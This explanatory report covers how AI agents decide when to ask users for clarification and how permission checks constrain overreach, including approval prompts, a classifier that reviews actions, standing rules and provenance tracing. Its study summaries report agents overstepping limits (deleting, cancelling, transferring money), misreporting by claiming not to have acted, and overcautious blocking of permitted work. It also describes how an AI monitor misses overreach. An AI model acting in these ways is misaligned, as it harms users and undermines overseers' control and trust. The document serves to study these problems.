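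Questions also tire people, so c can rise above two minutes. Bansal and colleagues describe an email assistant that keeps asking about tone, length and recipients although the user has already made her preferences clear. They suggest that an agent use context first. If a researcher asks for papers by "Peter Clark", the agent can choose the one in her field, or the one she has cited before, instead of asking which one she means. c also depends on when the agent asks. If the user is concentrating on something else and an interruption would take eight minutes of her time, the threshold for the cancellation falls from 0.97 to 0.87, and an agent that is 90% sure should act. It might do better to hold the question until she takes a break. LookOut had a simple version of this. It learned how long people took to read an email of a given length before scheduling anything, and could wait about that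 long before offering help.

If the user is away, asking a question does as much harm as the delay it causes. When a user ignored LookOut's question, it waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if it estimated that she probably wanted help. LookOut could safely give up because nobody had asked it for anything. But if a user asks for tomorrow's nine o'clock meeting to be cancelled and then boards a night flight, the guests may travel for nothing while the agent waits for her answer. The agent has to compare that harm with the 6 minutes it would lose on average by acting.

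Horvitz also recommends that an unsure agent respond by "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting from an email, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day. An agent could similarly prepare the cancellation and the notices for each of the two meetings, so the user only has to pick one when she lands.

### Noticing that something is missing

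Developers can't access the probabilities behind the text of many commercial models, so the easiest way to estimate p is to have the model write down how confident it is. But the same number can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because the shop has many similar shirts or because the user hasn't mentioned a colour or size, and asking the user a question would help more in the second case.

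Matsnev separates the two. At each step, the model writes the following in a single pass:

1. its reasoning;
2. its request uncertainty, with an explanation. The scale runs from 0 (the request settles everything) through 0.5 (the user probably has a preference she hasn't stated) to 1 (critical details are missing);
3. its next action;
4. its confidence in that action, with an explanation.

If the request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent asks a question instead of acting. The scores and explanations stay in the prompt so the model can use them later.

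Matsnev tested this approach on agents that act in a simulated online shop and a text-based simulated household. Half of the tasks were missing a detail, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. Agents that asked about one of these tasks received the full request. Matsnev scored five models by F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were about incomplete requests. In the household, the approach's average F1 was 73% higher than that of agents that reported a single confidence score, and 36% higher than that of agents that also kept that score in the prompt.

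The averages hide large differences between settings and models. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the tasks it asked about were incomplete. In the shop, these figures were only 11% and 27%. GLM-4.7 did much better there, with 83% and 69%. GPT-5.1 may have missed so many incomplete shopping requests because a request without a colour still reads as complete.

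The extra writing also seems to distract the model slightly. Agents with a single score had an average success rate of 28.6% across the five sets of tasks, compared with 27.0% for agents with two. In some of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action.

Matsnev's method estimates whether a request is complete, which is different from p in the rule, the chance that the best reading is right. It also uses the same threshold of 0.5 for every task, so the agent needs as much doubt to ask before an irreversible purchase as before a search.

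### Learning what to ask

An agent that knows something is missing still has to find a question that recovers it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, gave this job to a separate small model, called a clarifier:

1. The agent calls a tool and receives the result.
2. The clarifier reads the conversation and the result, and writes either a question or a note that none is needed.
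3. A simulated user answers the question.
4. The agent continues with the answer in its prompt.

They trained the clarifier with a reward for information gain, which measures how much an answer helps it predict the user's true goal:

reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

The averages are over the words, or parts of words, in a written description of the goal. Staying silent earns zero, and a needless question can earn less, because irrelevant text may make the goal harder to predict. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed them more freely, the clarifier could have earned the reward by asking a generic question every time.

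This study also tested acting agents on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks. The clarifier had trained only on retail. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it, and the clarifier asked about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success with it was 23.0%. In a further test with one agent, success peaked at a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit rose.

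Missing information was only part of the reason these agents failed. The smallest of the five models succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier, 17.8% with one, and 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it further. The clarifier also asks only after a tool call, which works well when a search fails for lack of an order number but is too late if the first call deletes a meeting.

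*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that trains a single model both to decide when to ask and to choose the question. Li, Wu and Meng tested it only on question answering, where the model either asks or answers and can't change anything. Their main test uses questions about financial tables, and about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table listed amounts for both 2018 and 2019. One model asked for more context, the user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

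On top of the usual reward for a correct answer, training uses two others. The first scores the question, by comparing how likely a frozen copy of the model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The second scores the decision to ask:

| | Asked | Didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Its two rewards had mostly separate effects. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for deciding whether to ask, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. When they removed the reward for the clarifying question itself, it still did so on 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

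Clear questions were much more common than ambiguous ones, so the 26% accounts for most of the model's clarifying questions. In 100 typical questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. The second reward, taken alone, also makes asking worthwhile whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three, however serious a mistake would be. This is reasonable when every mistake is a wrong answer, but an agent that both drafts emails and deletes calendar events would need a different threshold for each.

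The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, which weights several readings of a request, comes closest to Horvitz's rule and needs no training. The language model also proposes several questions. For each question, the method assumes each reading in turn is true, simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how well the best action would then turn out. It averages these estimates over the readings and subtracts a penalty for asking the question to get the value of asking. The agent asks only if this value is higher than the value of acting now.

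In the simulated cooking tasks, which test agents that take actions, the method asked only about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask. In question answering with GPT-5.4-mini, two alternatives that tried only to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate but asked for 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications, presumably because some of the clarifications did not affect the final answer. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one.

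### Stopping when something is wrong

Sometimes an agent shouldn't carry out a request at all, or should wait until someone has resolved a problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents recognise this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. The other version has a single change to the request, the data or the tools that gives the agent a reason to stop. For example, the user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document, but in the second version the official register gives the year as 2025.

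To pass the second version, the agent must refuse or ask for clarification without taking the action in question. An agent that always acts passes half of the tasks, as does one that always refuses, but neither passes both versions in any pair.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. On average, the models stopped in 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped, and did what was required in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted. The remaining 19.4% includes agents that tried to do the task and got stuck, so it is an upper limit on how often the models stopped needlessly. They got both versions of the task right in 45.7% of pairs.

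The two best models had almost the same overall score but different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of pairs right, acting correctly in 90.5% of cases and stopping correctly in 65.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% right and was the only model that was better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Newer models may do better, but models that improved at one skill didn't reliably improve at the other. Over successive versions, Claude and Gemini models became better at stopping, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at stopping.

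The reason for stopping made a large difference. The table averages the 17 models' results.

| Reason to stop | Both versions right |
|---|---|
| The tools can't do the task | 67% |
| A necessary tool fails | 56% |
| A risk appears during the work | 55% |
| A detail is missing from the request | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | 39% |
| The stakes are high | 36% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
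| Two sources of evidence disagree | 28% |

Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, perhaps because a failed call is hard to overlook. When instructions or evidence conflict, nothing prevents the agent from picking one side and carrying on. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the work, the agent carried on after a tool had returned information that should have stopped it.

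In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but failed to tell the user clearly that it had stopped, so the user might think the job was done. In 19.7%, it went ahead, and in 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. Seven models, for instance, cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

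These agents seem to take little account of L in the rule. They refused or asked in 63.0% of runs where the task would change something and 62.0% of runs where it only called for a report. Ji and colleagues similarly found that mentioning a live system barely affected whether agents acted. The comparison between change and report tasks is rough, though, because a wrong report can also be harmful and some changes are trivial.

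### At the start, midway or afterwards

Asking early saves work, but the agent may not yet know what to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much a late answer helps. They removed information from 84 tasks and then supplied it at a fixed point in the run, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the goal (what the user wanted) or the input (which data to use).

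| When the agent got the information | Tool use, goal | Tool use, input | Coding, goal | Coding, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal halfway through gave agents almost no benefit. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to agents having already committed to a wrong assumption. An answer can improve only the work that isn't built on that assumption, and nearly every step depends on the goal. A missing input affects fewer steps, and an agent can sometimes find it by exploring.

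Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results only partly support this. Late answers to questions about missing inputs lowered success from 0.33 to 0.25 in the tool-use tasks, but even the latest answers helped in the coding tasks. Timing made little difference in the office tasks because agents usually failed even with full instructions. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be chance.

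When models decided for themselves whether to ask a question, they asked late or not at all. Over 100 office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The best time to ask is probably after the agent has read the relevant data but before it has changed anything. Trinh and colleagues found that agents noticed far more gaps once they could inspect a database. Reading a calendar does no harm, and an agent that finds two meetings with a Sam tomorrow can put both names in its question, making it quicker to answer than one asked at the start.

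The remaining option is for the agent to act, tell the user what it assumed, and let her correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this in question answering, with a simulated user who corrected wrong answers. Their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods, because a correction supplied the same information as an answer. But the simulated user always replied, and showing a wrong answer has no side effects.

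Whether an agent should ask first or act and then report its assumption depends on whether the user reads the report in time. Suppose reading it takes half a minute and undoing a wrong cancellation takes five. At p = 0.90, acting and reporting takes the user 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1 minute on average, less than the two minutes a question takes. If the user overlooks three in ten reports, and each wrong cancellation missed this way takes up the full 60 minutes, the average rises to about 2.7 minutes and the agent should ask. It should also ask if a mistake would include sending an email to a client, which can't be undone.

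If the user could mean either of two Sams, the agent should ask which one before cancelling, because the answer settles both which meeting to cancel and whom to notify. It shouldn't also ask whether to notify the guest who has already declined. If it guesses wrong, that guest gets one unnecessary email or doesn't hear about the cancellation of a meeting he wasn't going to attend, so the agent can decide for itself and mention its choice in the closing message.

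## Checking whether the user authorised an action

When a limit is stated only in the conversation, only the agent enforces it, and Summer Yue's agent failed to. The harness can instead hold each action until it passes a separate check. That check can be a person who approves the action when the agent proposes it, a rule the user has set in advance for a whole class of actions, or a second language model that judges whether the user's request covers the action.

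For the meeting with Sam, the first check would show the user something like "Delete 'Budget review' and notify six guests?", with buttons to allow or deny it. A rule to ask before deleting anything would produce the same prompt, while a rule to allow calendar changes would let the agent delete the whole series. A second model would compare the user's request with the tool call. It should let the agent delete tomorrow's meeting but stop it from deleting every Wednesday meeting.

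### Approval prompts

Claude Code used to ask its users before it ran most commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the commands, because most are routine and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Plans are only loosely comparable to single commands because they contain more to disagree with. A user who rejects a plan can also tell Claude what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision.

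Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Some, for example, allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether.

People who face too many approval prompts stop reading them or find a way to turn them off, which security researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine,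 but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that users may approve actions repeatedly out of habit or a need to keep moving. A harness that stops asking after several approvals could therefore treat a tired user's approvals as a sign of trust. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, so that she can save her attention for those she can't.

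More informative approval prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

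| The prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. The volunteers also had nothing else to do, and half the actions they saw were unsafe. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take a working programmer 55 minutes.

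### How auto mode reads consent

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
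3. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services. Its first pass is a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass objects, the classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

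The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that, say, the user implicitly approved something earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, mainly for security. Without those results, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

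The basic rule is that the user has authorised only what she asked for. Anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until she approves it, even if it relates to her goal. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches the cluster and tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block the deletion because the agent chose the job, which might belong to someone else.

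This rule is stricter than agency law, which lets an agent do whatever is necessary or incidental to the task. Taken literally, it would also stop an agent from cancelling "my meeting with Sam", because the agent had to choose which event the user meant. The classifier has to judge how much of the agent's choice the user's words cover, and most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging this.

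In March, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 real cases of overreach, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. It could also treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

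The miss rate also depends on how often Anthropic is willing to block ordinary work. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second pass removed nearly all of those wrong blocks but also let more overreach through.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

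### People against the classifier

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, after a study comparing the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

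The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Running both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired reviewer adds very little to the classifier.

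Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the drop, but unless the vendor randomised when those commands appeared, some of it could reflect differences between testers, because those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the study's design probably favoured the classifier. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, the kind of action the classifier's rules target, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a wrong approval couldn't damage anything of theirs. Programmers protecting their own company's database might refuse more often. Even so, a refusal rate of 17% at the start of a session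 is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

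### Willison's objection

On the day auto mode came out, Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature", so the same action may pass one time and fail another time. His main concern was hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files, but the objection applies equally to judging consent. Anthropic acknowledges in its original announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. Willison would rather run agents in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections.

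Anthropic says that sandboxes are safe but hard to maintain. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't determine whether the user asked for an action, because an agent that can cancel a user's meeting with Sam can also delete the user's other meetings.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that users can combine the sandbox for shell commands with auto mode. Anthropic's configuration guide states that the harness applies the user's own rules for denying an action or asking about it before it consults the classifier. A user who never wants Claude to delete a remote branch can therefore set a fixed rule against it and leave less obvious cases to the classifier.

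By August, Willison had come to agree that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through and wants more independent confirmation. He also plans to work harder on keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### When nobody has stated the limit

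Independent tests of auto mode with vague requests give much worse results than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and clearing out old files. Each request makes the user's intent clear but leaves the exact targets or the risk unclear. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond the permitted targets.

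More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the overreach and blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 17% because AmPermBench consists entirely of requests designed to be ambiguous, while Anthropic's cases came from its employees' daily work.

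Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* to find out why checkers fail. They tested the checkers in late-2026 versions of three coding agents. The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in OpenAI's Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so there was no clear sign that they could tell the two apart.

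The main reason was missing information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The answer key permits deleting only her own files, but neither her request nor anything the agent read includes this restriction. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only unstated rules of this kind. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component it covered, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

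| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figure for Claude Code is 67% here and 54% above because the checker's decisions varied between runs. It approved 13 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third. Willison objected to this kind of inconsistency, which was considerable when the request left the limit unclear.

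Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach with a stronger model. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one action in 24, but this was because it refused to give a verdict at the second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

More information about the targets, such as who owned each file, reduced misses overall only once the limit was explicit. This makes sense, because knowing that a file belongs to a colleague matters only if the user wanted to spare colleagues' files. With the limit stated, letting the checking models read earlier tool results reduced their average miss rate from 9% to 2%.

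A checker can also recognise that an action isn't authorised and approve it anyway. Codex rates the user's authorisation for an action and the action's risk. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. For nearly all of the 16, it gave reasons such as the action being small or reversible.

The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while a real user might not think of the restriction.

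Some of the misses may not have been the checker's mistake, since a checker can't enforce a rule that nobody has told it. But under Anthropic's own principle, Claude Code's classifier should have blocked the deletion of a colleague's files even without the rule. The agent chose those files, so the user hadn't authorised deleting them. The agent could also have asked her which files she meant, but auto mode discourages Claude from stopping to ask clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. When the agent asks fewer questions, the classifier has fewer statements from the user to judge by.

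### Standing rules that mostly say "ask"

A user could supply the missing limits once, as standing rules, instead of repeating them in every request. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

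One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Every action approved by hand | Model review | Standing rules |
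|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some later participants joined the rules group without random assignment, but the gaps were slightly larger among participants who joined before this began.

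The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. They were therefore asked about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Only ten participants chose "never" for private information, although every action in that category of the simulation was overreach.

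A preference for asking is understandable, because a broad rule can block actions the user wants or allow ones they don't. "Never delete" would protect an old timesheet, but it would also stop the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary that the user had asked it to remove. The "never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

But the choice of "ask" can't explain the whole gap, because the first group received a prompt for every action and still blocked more. When prompted, people who had set rules approved all seven kinds of overreach more often than the first group did. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them, but Yan's experiment doesn't test this. They didn't report feeling less in control than the first group.

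The model review worked better than its overall result suggests. Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed the actions before the study, flagged all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 required ones. The protection failed when people then approved 46% of the overreach it had flagged. Blocking everything the model flagged, as Claude Code's auto mode does, would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three required actions. Blocking that many required actions would be a serious drawback in everyday use, and a scripted day with seven fairly plain cases may have been easy for the model.

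Counting these approvals as failures is also questionable. Someone who clicks "Allow" on travel insurance has authorised it, and may be glad of the suggestion. Yan's labels record whether the original tasks covered an action, not whether the participant wanted it. However, 56 of the prompts concerned kinds of action that the same person had earlier answered "never" to, and 24 of those were approved. Some people had presumably reconsidered, while others may have clicked without thinking.

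### Why people caught more in Yan's study

Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach when they approved every action by hand, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue can explain only a little of this difference, since the testers refused just 17% at the start of a session.

Yan's participants saw overreach in seven of 18 actions, so they had reason to keep looking for it, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", while the testers had to work out what a command would do. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, and they finished in about 11 minutes. The testers were trying to write software, and each prompt interrupted them.

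The study by Hossain and colleagues is a useful comparison because its participants also had nothing to do except supervise. Half of the actions they saw were unsafe. They refused 45% of the unsafe actions when the prompt gave only a short description of each action, and 76% when it also explained the consequence and the user's limits. Attention and clear information therefore both seem to matter, but the studies used different actions and different people, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributes.

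Everyday work with an agent is closer to Anthropic's test. Dangerous actions are rare, the user is busy, and many approval prompts contain commands. But an agent could still ask for approval only on a few important decisions and describe them in plain words, such as "This will delete all 40 Wednesday meetings and email seven people."

### Predicting what the user would allow

If people won't write decisive rules, a system could try to learn them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which of their data an agent could share with tools such as a travel booking service. They could answer "always share" or "never share", or decide only for the current case and have the agent ask again next time.

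Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict the answers. It combined a language model, which used the person's earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, a method shopping sites use to recommend what similar customers bought. It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, and 94.4% of the quarter on which it was most confident. Automating only that quarter would leave the rest for the user to decide.

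These figures are less impressive than they look. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases in which people wanted the agent to ask again. A program that shared everything would have been right about 69% of the time, because that was the share of "always" answers among those that remained. The model was right only 66.9% of the time without any earlier decisions from the user, and 77.7% of the time with decisions from one to four requests. Even with the full history, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share.

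A model trained to predict people's data-sharing decisions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Participants often shared data that a task didn't need, and 97% did so at least once. When they wrongly believed the data was necessary, they shared it in 78.2% of cases.

Collaborative filtering has the further problem that other people's choices can't give the agent this user's permission. Predictions seem better suited to choosing which questions to ask the user, or to suggesting a rule for her to confirm. For example, if she has approved five notices to the same colleague, the agent could offer to send that colleague notices without asking, while still asking before it sends any to clients.

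### Tracing each part of an action to its source

A checker can also look for evidence behind each part of an action instead of giving one general judgement. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, borrow this approach from databases, where provenance means the record of where a piece of data came from. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to apply three tests to each action that would change something:

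1. The tool must suit a step of the task. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. Every value that the agent should have looked up must follow from the request or an earlier tool result. The value doesn't have to appear word for word. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
3. No different action may pass the first two tests. If one does, the request is underspecified, and the agent would be acting on a guess.

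For the third test, the system prompts the language model to identify which actions the context supports. The prompt leaves out the action the agent proposed, because the model might otherwise just produce reasons to support that action.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether each action matched the user's request, and averaged the results over 11 models. In 148 faulty runs, mostly involving underspecified requests, the single prompt missed 44.3% and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. In 62 faulty runs on office tasks, the miss rates were 32.4% and 18.7%. Much of the improvement came from the three tests themselves, since a model asked to apply them all in one prompt missed 14.7% of the first set and 20.9% of the second.

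With the stricter tests, the false alarm rate on correct runs rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, but there were only 34 such runs, too few to show whether the increase is real. The system intervened in 13.0% of 326 successful office runs, compared with 31.2% for the single prompt. It averaged 3.6 model calls per case, which cost about one cent and took several seconds.

For the request about Sam, the system would trace the event's identifier to the calendar search and the date to "tomorrow". It should stop the agent from deleting the whole series, because nothing in the request supports doing so. If there were two Sams, it should block the cancellation and have the agent ask which one the user meant.

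The third test doesn't account for how likely each reading is or how much harm a mistake would do, so it could interrupt the user over a 10% chance of spoiling a draft. The system also starts from the agent's own plan, so a mistaken plan can make a wrong action look justified. It doesn't check text that the agent writes. When the agent lets everyone know, the system could confirm that each address belongs to a guest, but it wouldn't stop the agent from offering to meet on Thursday instead.

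## How open-ended requests change reliability

A Delete button is reliable if it deletes the selected object every time. Delegated work needs a broader definition, because the agent also chooses the object, the steps and where to stop. An agent is reliable at a task if it consistently produces the result the user intended and stays within what she authorised. An agent that deletes a whole series of Wednesday meetings whenever the user wants one date cancelled is consistent but not reliable.

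*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks consistency down further into whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money. The steps matter even when the outcome is right, because an agent that takes different steps each time is harder to audit and can fail in different ways.

### How small errors multiply

The request about Sam leaves the agent five things to decide. If it decides each one correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets all five right in 77% of requests (0.95⁵). If it is right 99% of the time on each, it gets all five right in 95% of requests. Longer tasks involve more decisions, so the chance of getting them all right falls quickly.

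| Independent choices | 95% right on each | 99% right on each | 99.9% right on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

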